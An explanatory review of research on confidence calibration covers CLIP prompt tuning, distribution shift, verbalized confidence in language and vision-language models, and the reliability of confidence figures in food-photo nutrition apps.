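Developers often use prompt tuning to make CLIP more accurate on their own labels. This adjusts the template and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. CoOp, a standard method, replaces the words "a photo of a" with adjustable vectors and trains them on a few labelled photos, often 16 per label.

*Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 11 datasets. It split each dataset's labels in half, tuned the template on photos from one half (the "base" labels), and tested the model on each half separately. For the other half (the "new" labels), the model had the names to choose from but had seen no example photos during tuning. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of test. The table gives ECE in percentage points, before any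 correction, for Food-101 (photos of 101 dishes), aircraft models, satellite images and the average of all 11 datasets.

| Labels tested | Template | Food-101 | Aircraft | Satellite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Original | 1.6 | 3.0 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| Base | CoOp, 2024 paper | 2.6 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Base | CoOp, 2026 paper | 3.7 | 25.7 | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| New | Original | 1.8 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 4.4 |
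| New | CoOp, 2024 paper | 3.8 | 28.4 | 12.7 | 13.8 |
| New | CoOp, 2026 paper | 3.0 | 30.4 | 11.9 | 12.5 |

Tuning roughly tripled the average error on the new labels in both papers, but it sometimes helped on the base labels. In the 2026 tests, accuracy on the base satellite labels rose from 57% to 90%, and the ECE fell from 8.4 points to less than 2. Results on Food-101 changed little, perhaps because CLIP was already right on about 90% of its photos.

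The two papers report very different ECEs for the base aircraft labels, 5.6 points in one and 25.7 in the other. Both used the same version of CLIP and 16 photos per label, but they trained with different settings, including the size of each adjustment. Calibration after tuning can therefore depend on details that a user never sees. For the original template, the two papers' figures are identical in all but one case, so the later paper's figures are probably not a separate measurement.

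*Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and Wei, 2025) traced the overconfidence to how CoOp moves the labels' vectors. Log loss pulls the correct label's vector towards the photo's and pushes the others away. The photo's vector stays fixed, so the labels' vectors end up further apart. This affects the new labels too, because they share the tuned template. In the noodle example, the similarities might change from 0.270, 0.254 and 0.240 to 0.270, 0.240 and 0.220, which would raise the confidence in pad thai from 80% to 95%.

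Tuning raised average accuracy on the base labels from 69% to 83%, so higher confidence is appropriate there. On the new labels, accuracy fell from 74% to 62%, so the extra confidence was misplaced.

Some methods limit how far the labels can move from their original positions. One of these, KgCoOp, kept the average ECE on new labels at 4.5 points, compared with 14.6 for CoOp. But it also held confidence down on the base labels, where accuracy had risen to 82%, so the model became underconfident there, with an ECE of 5.8 points.

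A different technique, test-time prompt tuning, adjusts the template separately for each photo a user submits. It has no correct label to learn from, so it makes the model's predictions on slightly altered copies of the photo more decisive, which raises confidence whether or not the answer is right. *Prompting without Panic* (Hebbalaguppe, Kandar and colleagues, 2025) reports results for CLIP on the same 11 datasets, without splitting the labels. Test-time tuning raised average accuracy from 63.7% to 65%, but it also raised ECE from 4.4 points to 11.6. ECE rose from 2.4 to 4.0 on Food-101, from 5.1 to 16.8 on aircraft, and from 7.4 to 21.5 on satellite images.

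### Unfamiliar photos

When photos differ from those used in training, a problem called distribution shift, a classifier's accuracy usually falls more than its confidence. The classifier can still score one label much higher than the others for a blurred or oddly angled photo, and softmax then converts those scores into a high percentage for that label. Ordinary training includes few such photos, so it does little to lower confidence on them.

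Hekler and colleagues measured this on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photos collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the three older models but fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the three newer ones. The newer models had started out underconfident, so the shift to new photos partly cancelled their original error. For example, a model that is right on 86% of familiar photos at an average confidence of 77% is underconfident by 9 points. If accuracy then drops by 10 points on unfamiliar photos and confidence by 4, the gap shrinks to 3 points, even though the model is wrong more often.

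A classifier that is well calibrated on familiar photos may be poorly calibrated on other images. Wang, Li and Wei used CoOp to tune CLIP's prompt template on ImageNet, which lowered ECE on that dataset from 1.9 points to 1.1. On ImageNet-A, a set of photos chosen because an earlier network had trouble with them, accuracy was 47.8% with either template, but ECE was 8.3 points with the original template and 15.3 with the tuned one. Tuning also raised ECE on sketches, from 4.9 points to 8.4, but lowered it from 3.5 to 0.8 on ImageNet-R, the set of drawings and other renditions.

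Miscalibration also varies with the task. On microscope images of tissue, *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* reports more than 90% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) near zero for every model tested, even though the images were unlike those the models had first learned from. Roschewitz and colleagues found that methods that improved calibration under distribution shift often made it worse on familiar images.

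### Things that aren't on the list

Softmax gives percentages even for a photo of something that isn't on the label list, and the top one can be high. Suppose someone gives CLIP a photo of a bowl of laksa, and the only labels are the three noodle dishes. None fits well, so the similarities might be just 0.170, 0.154 and 0.140. Each is 0.1 lower than for the real pad thai, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the percentages are again 80%, 16% and 4%. They don't show that the similarities were all low, which was a sign that none of the labels fitted.

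Standard calibration tests miss the overconfidence caused by photos that match none of the classifier's labels, because every test photo matches one. Suppose a food app gives 80% confidence on each of 100 photos, 90 of which show dishes on its list. If it is perfectly calibrated on those 90, as a standard test would find, it gets 72 right. It gets the other 10 wrong, so its accuracy across all 100 is 72%, 8 points below the confidence it displayed.

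Adding labels can help, but it changes the percentages for other photos. If the developer added "laksa" and its similarity to the real pad thai photo were 0.265, the confidence in pad thai would drop from 80% to 54%, even though the photo and the model were the same.

### Labels that look alike

Classifiers make more mistakes when labels are similar, but their percentages can still be accurate. With its original template, CLIP identified only 28% of the base aircraft correctly, yet its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 3 percentage points. CLIP gives lookalike planes close similarity scores, so softmax splits the percentage among them and the top label's confidence stays low.

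A longer list of options has a similar effect. In the split tests, CLIP chose among about 50 dishes and was right on 90% of the base photos and 91% of the new ones. When Hebbalaguppe and colleagues had it choose among all 101 dishes, accuracy fell to 84%. The ECE was still only 2.4 points, so the average confidence must have fallen too.

Prompt tuning can remove this protection by pushing lookalike labels apart. In the 2026 tests, CoOp was right on 25% of the new aircraft photos and had an ECE of 30.4 points. If all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 55%. After tuning, ECE on new labels was lowest for the datasets of dishes, pets and common objects, and tuned CLIP was right on more than 90% of the photos in each.

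### Good averages and badly calibrated labels

Because ECE pools all labels, it can be low even when confidence is badly calibrated for a particular label. Suppose an app labels 100 photos "ramen" and 100 "pho", all at 80% confidence. If 95 of the ramen answers and 65 of the pho answers are right, overall accuracy is 80% and the ECE is zero. But the app is underconfident by 15 points on its ramen answers and overconfident by 15 points on its pho answers.

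Wang and colleagues (2024) found such differences when they grouped a tuned CLIP model's answers by label on a dataset of car models. The farther a new label's vector was from those of the base labels, the more overconfident the model tended to be when it chose that label. CLIP uses the same multiplier for every label, so changing it can't correct both overconfidence on some labels and underconfidence on others. When the researchers chose the multiplier to suit the new labels, average ECE across the 11 datasets fell from 13.8 points to 7.6 on those labels but rose from 3.0 to 13.1 on the base ones.

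Calibration for single labels is also hard to measure. Food-101's test of new labels has 15,000 photos but only about 300 of each dish. If a model is right on 80% of 300 photos, the 95% confidence interval for its true hit rate runs from about 75% to 84%, so a gap of 3 or 4 points between confidence and accuracy for one dish could easily be due to chance.

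## When a language model states its confidence, how often is it right?

Language models are usually right less often than their stated confidence suggests, and the gap is widest on hard questions. On easy questions, many models are right more often than they state. Some of the newest models state confidence that nearly matches their accuracy on one test, while others remain far too confident on harder tests.

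### How testers get the number

Testers ask for verbalized confidence in different ways. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, told four models to answer each question and rate their confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked for a probability for every option in a multiple-choice question and took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Others ask for confidence in a separate step after the answer, or ask for a forecast before the model attempts the question.

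When the model writes "90%", its token probabilities at that point are the probabilities of writing each possible number. It might give "90" a probability of 0.6 and "95" a probability of 0.3, but neither is the probability that the dish is pad thai. The stated percentage can also differ from the token probabilities of the answer, as the experiment on Gemma 3 27B showed.

Token probabilities aren't always a better guide than stated confidence. Many tests let a model reason before it answers, and once it has written "therefore the answer should be C", the final C gets a very high probability whether or not it is right. Michael and colleagues compared the two kinds of confidence in GPT-4o and two Llama models and found similar expected calibration error (ECE), with the stated numbers often slightly better, but they warn that this effect distorts their comparison.

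### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, all since superseded. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The researchers registered their plan in advance and used six sets of questions: true-or-false trivia, science questions, logic puzzles from a law school admission test, reading questions from a college admission test, ready-made answers for the models to judge, and a new test called LifeEval.

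That average combines errors in opposite directions. The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they were right 58.6% of the time, and on the ready-made answers, about half of which were deliberately false. All except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, were underconfident on the science and reading questions, which were easy for the models.

Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. It can arise simply because confidence varies less than accuracy does. For example, a model that states 75% on every question is underconfident by 20 points on questions it gets right 95% of the time, and overconfident by 25 points on questions it gets right half the time.

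Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary only the difficulty of the questions, since different question sets also differ in other ways. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability for any guess. A guess is almost certain to be within 20 years for a man who is already 80, but unlikely to be within one year for almost anyone.

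For the one-year range, the models stated 34.2% on average and the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%. Individual models differed widely, although nearly all of them guessed about equally well:

| Model | Stated confidence | True probability | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 2.5 |
| GPT-o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 2.9 |
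| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% | 18.5 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 26.7 |

The first two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The study's five reasoning models had an average ECE of 3.7 points on LifeEval, compared with 15.0 for the other six models. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for every point of added difficulty, as it would if its stated confidence didn't change with difficulty at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by about a tenth of a point.

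LifeEval is an unusual test because a model may have seen the life tables in training and can tell from the question how hard it is, which it can't do with a trivia question. The results for the other sets cover only the questions that every model answered in a usable form, so they include only 86 of the 230 logic puzzles.

People show the same effect, but the models' confidence seems to respond even less to difficulty. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues) reports this for Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The human participants in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) answered 66% of the questions correctly and were far less overconfident than any model with similar accuracy. These comparisons also used older models.

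### Which models do better?

The largest comparison, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test covering subjects from physics to law. It measured confidence in three ways: a number the model wrote, the token probabilities of its whole response, and hedging words such as "probably" or "might". A second language model scored how much uncertainty the hedging in each response conveyed.

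The hedging words did best, with ECE and AUROC both about 10% better than the next-best method. So a model's phrasing may be more informative than the percentage it states. But the second model, which scored the hedging, sometimes gave small models' responses low confidence because the responses ignored the instructions. Many of those responses were also wrong, which made the small models' hedging look more informative than it was. Tao and colleagues also checked the second model's scoring only on a small scale.

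Larger models generally had better calibration and discrimination, although the gains levelled off. Turning on reasoning in the Qwen3 models improved both. More accurate models were not always better calibrated. GPT-4.1 was among the most accurate models but had poor calibration, while the largest Qwen3 model, with reasoning on, was about 15 points less accurate but among the best on all three kinds of confidence. Discrimination was over 10% better in subjects such as mathematics and physics than in law and history, perhaps because a model can check a calculation more easily than a remembered fact.

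*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 newer models by Brier score, where lower is better, and likewise found that larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point, with scores of 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. A model's generation was a less reliable guide to its score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation, scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% on every question. Brier scores also reward accuracy, so part of these differences is not due to calibration.

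*ConfidenceBench* also found underconfidence in strong models. On questions whose answers were unavailable to them, they defaulted to 25% confidence, the expected accuracy of a blind guess, but they were right far more often than that.

Ghosh and Panday report the most extreme result. They gave each of four models 6,000 questions from four standard tests.

| Model | Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
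|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 80.9% | 0.185 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 75.4% | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.9% | 70.9% | 0.272 |
| Kimi K2 | 95.7% | 23.3% | 0.726 |

Researchers have compared Kimi K2 to people who overestimate themselves because they lack skill (the Dunning-Kruger effect), but the figures for Kimi K2 are probably wrong. Its reported accuracy on HellaSwag, a test with four options per question, was 6.6%, or about 99 of 1,500 questions. Random guessing would have got about 375 right. A model that understands the questions at all shouldn't do much worse than chance, so the software that read or marked its answers probably failed.

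Some of the confidence data must be wrong too. Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings had a reported mean of 86.0 and a standard deviation of 41.0, but the largest possible standard deviation with that mean on a scale from 0 to 100 is about 34.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported standard deviation of 16.1 is also impossible, since the limit for its mean of 99.5 is about 7. The finding that Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best calibrated is therefore also doubtful.

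Even with clean data, this pattern wouldn't need a psychological explanation, because when models state similar confidence, the least accurate is the most overconfident. The same caution applies to *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), which found that weaker models were overconfident on programming questions, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its performance.

### Newer models on very hard questions

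Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, became a common test of calibration because it was so hard when it appeared. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported that leading models had both low accuracy and poor calibration on it. Scale Labs, part of the company that helped create the exam, calculates calibration error by squaring the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy, averaging them and taking the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE.

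Earlier models were very poorly calibrated. *Why Leading AI Models Flunk the New ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’ Benchmark*, a secondary account from besthub.dev, reports calibration errors of 89% for GPT-4o and above 70% for early reasoning models. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, April 2025) reported significantly lower errors for those two models than for their predecessors.

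Part of the measured error came from faults in the exam. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that gives the right one at 95% confidence is scored as confidently wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) repaired faulty questions and answers and retested several models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40% to 48%, and its calibration error fell from 56% to 49%. On the repaired questions alone, its accuracy rose from 19% to 49%, and its calibration error fell from 74% to 45%.

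Those figures also suggest that the model's confidence hardly varied. In all four cases, accuracy and calibration error add up to between 93% and 97%, which is what a model would get by stating roughly 95% on nearly every question. The repairs improved its calibration by making more of its answers count as right.

The most demanding test so far used unsolved mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. The same model family then worked on them for almost three weeks. Khaitan and colleagues removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87.

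| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 open problems, but it solved 9. The forecasts were poor as probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.351 (lower is better), whereas stating 10% for every problem would have scored about 0.093. They were still useful for choosing what to work on, because the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more and only 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, where 0.5 is chance.

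The way the model chose its problems probably made the overconfidence look worse. A list of problems that a model rates above 50% will include many where it overestimated its chances of success and leave out those where it underestimated them. The model also made these forecasts before it had a solution to examine.

Forecasts of this kind don't seem to improve reliably with newer models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict their success on coding tasks and found that newer and larger models typically didn't predict it more accurately, although Anthropic's Claude models improved from one generation to the next. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of scientific experiments, and their confidence ratings didn't distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. Human experts' ratings of how predictable each experiment was did correlate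 with accuracy.

Models also give wrong answers with high confidence on questions with known answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 167 wrong answers in the part of the test with buried evidence, 120 (72%) came with confidence above 80, and only 15 with confidence below 50. Even a calibrated model gets some high-confidence answers wrong, but the paper found that answers with confidence of 90 to 100 were right far less often than their stated confidence.

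### Why the numbers are too high

**Round numbers.** Michael and colleagues, too, found that models prefer round numbers. On LifeEval, 91.4% of the confidence figures from non-reasoning models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% of those from reasoning models. Fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of 5%. Michael and colleagues suggest that the models imitate people, who also round their estimates.

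Rounding has little effect on calibration, since rounding to the nearest 5% moves a number by at most 2.5 points. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave a multiple of 5% about 90% of the time, yet its expected calibration error (ECE) on LifeEval was only 4.0 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a higher ECE, 9.8 points, although it gave multiples of 5% only 49% of the time. The larger problem is giving the same high number for easy and hard questions.

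If people prefer confident answers, post-training that rewards preferred answers could teach models to state high confidence whether or not they are right. Michael and colleagues offer this explanation, as do Ghosh and Panday, but neither team tested it.

Tao and colleagues compared Qwen3 models before and after post-training and found that calibration and discrimination improved for all three kinds of confidence. That counts against a simple claim that post-training ruins calibration. But a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may be bad at reporting confidence on request, which would make its score easy to improve on. Companies also use different post-training methods and rewards, so results from one model family may not apply to others.

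Stated confidence may partly reflect how likely a model is to stand by an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this in eight models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of a later choice. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

Kumaran found that models' written confidence ratings separated answers the model later gave from those it withheld better than they separated right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC difference of 0.16. Token probabilities showed no such difference. In the four models that answered without reasoning, token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the written ratings did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

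A difference like this could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 70%, its ratings perfectly predict whether it answers, but predict correctness less well, because some answers rated 60% are right and some rated 90% are wrong.

Kumaran tested whether written confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness by removing the part that token probabilities could predict. If it were, the remainder should have been noise. For confidence given on a labelled scale, the remainder still predicted whether the model would give its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether the answer was right (0.49, about chance).

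This test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the information a model has about whether its answer is correct. That assumption is reasonable for the models that answered directly, but less so for the four reasoning models. In those models, written confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of the seven comparisons where both were available.

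Kumaran also examined Gemma 4 31B's internal state just after it had answered, before it was offered the choice. From that state, a simple classifier predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later give the answer. The same method predicted correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.66.

Commitment is still related to correctness, since every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points depending on the test. AUROC doesn't measure how high the confidence numbers are overall, so Kumaran's result can't explain why average confidence is too high. It helps explain how a wrong answer can come with high stated confidence, because the model may be ready to give that answer to a user for reasons unrelated to whether it is right.

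### Does the wording of the request matter?

A model's stated confidence would be hard to interpret if small changes in wording moved it a lot. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Calibration Is Not Enough* with 11 models, including GPT-4o and several Llama and Qwen models. They kept each question the same and reworded the instruction in ten ways, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". They then compared the confidence each model stated across the wordings for which its answer kept the same meaning.

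Stated confidence barely changed across the rewordings, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point on a set of science questions and 2 points on PopQA, a set of trivia questions. Changing the request for confidence had a larger effect. Xia and colleagues' robustness score, which is 1 minus the average standard deviation, was 0.913 for those changes and 0.986 for changes to the instruction. These scores correspond to typical spreads of about 9 points and 1 point, and a 9-point difference is enough to turn an 80% into an 89%.

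Stable confidence is useful only if it still changes when the meaning of the answer changes. If a model usually names Canberra as the capital of Australia but occasionally names Sydney, its confidence in the two should differ. Xia and colleagues also drew ten answers to each question and compared the stated confidence of answers with the same meaning and answers with different meanings. On the science questions, the average difference in confidence was only 3 points larger between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. On PopQA, it was 7 points larger.

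Another method is to ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability it assigns to the word "True". With this method, the corresponding differences were 18 and 25 points, so the models' token probabilities depended more on the answer's content than their written numbers did. The written numbers seem to depend mostly on the question, and they were badly calibrated on PopQA, with an expected calibration error of 0.61.

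Newer models have had less testing of this kind. *Look It Up* (2025) used two wordings to ask GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence on 100 questions, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. The models therefore ranked their answers similarly under both wordings. Ratings could still have been higher overall under one wording, because adding 10 points to every rating in one set would leave the correlation unchanged.

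*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that models trained on human preferences were particularly sensitive to how a question was worded. Asking the same question in several ways and combining the answers improved calibration.

The format of a question can matter more than its wording. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested nine older models with and without a list of possible answers. Adding the list cut ECE by up to 90%, but it also raised accuracy by up to 460% in relative terms. If a model stated 90% confidence with or without the list, and the list raised its accuracy from 15% to 84%, its ECE would fall from 75 points to 6. A low ECE on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence that the same model's confidence will match its accuracy when a user asks an open question.

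### Stated confidence about images

Vision-language models answer questions about images in text, so they can also state their confidence in text. *Overconfidence is Key* (Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) tested two early models, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, on difficult scenes and object counting, and found both overconfident most of the time.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Borszukovszki and colleagues (2025) on GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all now superseded. They added noise, blur or heavy compression to images at five levels of severity. Calibration error grew as the images got worse, and the models remained overconfident throughout. Models that refused to answer more often were better calibrated, because they avoided some confident mistakes.

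Borszukovszki and colleagues couldn't compare the stated numbers with those models' token probabilities, because the companies that own the models don't reveal them. Ferdous made the comparison with two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, giving each 100 food photos with four possible dish names per photo. Ferdous then repeated the test with compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilting and reduced resolution, each at three levels.

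Qwen2-VL was right on 99% of the clean photos and at least 87% of the degraded ones in every condition except the darkest, where accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Its average stated confidence was between 87% and 90% in every condition, which was about 10 points too low on clean photos and 65 points too high on the darkest ones.

Ferdous's main finding is that token probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence did. On 100 clean photos, AUROC was 0.92 for token probabilities and 0.49 for stated confidence. But Qwen2-VL made only one mistake on those photos, so both figures depend on a single wrong answer.

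Conditions with more mistakes are more informative:

| Condition | Wrong answers (of about 100) | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Token probabilities did better in the first three, although there were still few mistakes. In severe low light, where warnings mattered most, neither signal was good, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. Average token probability fell by about 6 points there, while accuracy fell by 77 points.

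SmolVLM gave a usable confidence number in only one of five trial runs, so Ferdous could study only its token probabilities. Those probabilities also separated right from wrong answers, but less clearly. SmolVLM and Qwen2-VL each have about 2 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind leading chatbots. Ferdous used only one prompt to ask Qwen2-VL for its confidence and notes that the prompt may have contributed to the model's near-constant answer of 90%.

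Larger and newer models can be much better calibrated. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) asked models whether portraits were real or AI-made. Most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident. The most overconfident, Llama 4 Maverick, averaged 87.5% confidence and was right 58.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leading models tested in July, had an average confidence within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy.

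A model's average confidence can match its overall accuracy without being calibrated at each level, but the July models' confidence was also more informative. It was up to 12.4 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, compared with 7.8 points for the best June model and almost no difference for most of the others.

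## Can the confidence figure in a food-photo app be trusted?

A food app's confidence percentage can be a fair guide to whether it has named a dish correctly, but the evidence is much worse for its estimates of grams, carbohydrate and calories. In one test, a vision-language model gave an average confidence of 73.6% that its weight estimates for trays of food were within 50 g, but only 19.4% were.

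### Four steps from photo to nutrients

To report the carbohydrate in a plate of pad thai, an app typically names the dish, works out its ingredients, estimates the weight of the food, and looks up the nutrients per gram. If it estimates 300 g and its database lists 25 g of carbohydrate per 100 g, the app shows 75 g. If the plate holds 400 g, the correct figure is 100 g, so the app's figure is 25 g too low even though it named the dish correctly.

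Researchers can test the first step with ordinary image classifiers. In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) tested a ResNet-50 on Food-101. It was right on 81.7% of the photos and had an ECE of 8.0 points, or 3.2 after a standard correction. VGG16, an older design, was right on only 44.7% and had an ECE of 20.0 points before correction. CLIP's ECE of 2.4 points on the same 101 dishes suggests that confidence in a dish name can match accuracy quite closely, at least when each photo shows one dish and that dish is on the list.

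The weight is harder to estimate because a single photo doesn't contain enough information. There are three main gaps:

- **Scale.** If one bowl of noodles is twice as wide, deep and tall as another, and the camera is twice as far away, the two photos look the same. The larger bowl holds eight times as much food.
- **Density.** A bowl of breakfast cereal and a bowl of rice can fill the same space and differ several times over in weight.
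- **Hidden ingredients.** Oil soaks into noodles and sugar dissolves in sauce. A tablespoon of oil adds about 120 kcal and is nearly invisible.

A coin or a plate of known size helps with scale, but not with density or hidden ingredients.

Lian tested whether knowing the ingredients helps a model estimate weight. Qwen3-VL-32B's estimates for cafeteria dishes were off by an average of 60.3 g from the photo alone and 64.4 g when Lian also supplied the true ingredient names, a difference that could be due to chance. On three other collections of photos, supplying the true food names changed the average error by about 11 g at most, on trays where the error was already 248.5 g. So even if an app's 99% confidence in a food's name were fully justified, the user would learn little from it about the food's weight.

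Ingredient names matter for the nutrient lookup, and the model often missed ingredients. When Lian had it choose from a list of 555 ingredient names, it found only 23% of those in the dishes. It mostly missed oils, seasonings and hidden components. Lian then calculated calories from the ingredients the model had recognized, using the true total weight of each dish. The results were still off by an average of 79 to 100 kcal, depending on the method, for dishes that averaged 258 kcal.

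### A probability of being within 50 g

Most food apps don't specify what their percentage refers to, whereas Lian's prompt asked about a total within 50 g of the true weight. He compared Qwen's answers with the results on four collections of photos:

| Photos | Average stated confidence | Within 50 g | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cafeteria dishes (Nutrition5k) | 74.5% | 60.8% | 13.7 points |
| Studio photos of standard portions (ASA24) | 72.5% | 57.8% | 14.7 points |
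| Single whole foods beside a coin (ECUSTFD) | 88.0% | 67.0% | 21.0 points |
| Central Asian foods, mostly on meal trays (FPB) | 73.6% | 19.4% | 54.2 points |

(The 60.8% is slightly higher than the 60.4% for all 502 cafeteria dishes, perhaps because it leaves out photos for which the model gave no usable answer.)

The model was overconfident on all four. Expected calibration error (ECE) can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and the overall hit rate, so it was at least 13.7 points on the cafeteria dishes and at least 54.2 on the trays.

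The trays had a median weight of 456 g, while the cafeteria dishes averaged about 200 g. This made the 50 g margin stricter for the trays, since an estimate for a tray of median weight had to be within about 11% to count as correct. Qwen typically estimated 0.69 times the true weight on these photos, which would put a 456 g tray at about 315 g, or 141 g too low. A calibrated model would have been less confident about such heavy meals, but Qwen's average confidence was less than one point lower than on the cafeteria dishes.

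Its confidence also barely separated good estimates from bad ones. The AUROC was between 0.43 and 0.57 across the four collections, close to chance. An app that hid low-confidence estimates would therefore have hidden roughly the same share of good estimates as bad ones.

The prompt may have contributed to these results. It defined confidence as a probability, but it also listed which numbers to use for which kinds of photo, such as 80 to 89 for mostly clear portions and 60 to 79 for mixed foods or weak scale cues. These two instructions can conflict. A photo of a single apple beside a coin is clear and has a good scale cue, so a model following the list would give a high number whether or not it can estimate the apple's weight accurately. This might explain why confidence was highest for the whole foods, at 88.0%.

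The required format also put the confidence on the first line, above the gram estimates, so Qwen had to state its confidence in a total it had not yet written. In the experiment on Gemma 3 27B, much of the useful information about confidence appeared in the model's internal state just after its answer, so a prompt that asks for the estimate first might do better, though Lian didn't test that.

The result covers one open model and one confidence prompt. A second model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, made weight errors of similar size, but Lian reports no confidence figures for it. The weights in the studio collection are standard values for each stated portion, not measurements of the food, so some of the misses there may come from errors in the labels.

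### Why 90% ranges fail on other photos

Lian's own model, trained on the weighed cafeteria dishes, had an average error of 24.8 g on new dishes from that cafeteria, less than half Qwen's. On the other three collections it was no more accurate than Qwen, and on the trays it was far worse, with an average error of 467.5 g.

Its 90% ranges failed on the same groups of photos. They contained the true weight for 89.8% of the cafeteria dishes, but for only 32.1% of the studio portions, 49.3% of the whole foods and 0.9% of the trays. Each range ran from the estimate divided by 1.35 to the estimate multiplied by 1.35, so it contained the true weight only if the estimate was between 0.74 and 1.35 times that weight.

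Framing explains much of the model's failure on the trays. The cafeteria photos all came from one overhead camera, so the model could learn how much food weighed from how large it looked at that distance. The same food looks smaller in photos taken from farther away or at an angle. On the trays, the model typically predicted 14% of the true weight. For a 456 g tray, it would estimate about 64 g, with a 90% range of roughly 47 to 86 g.

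The range is narrow because its width is proportional to the estimate. The typical width was 101 g on the cafeteria dishes but 28 g on the trays, so users would have seen the narrowest ranges where the model was least accurate.

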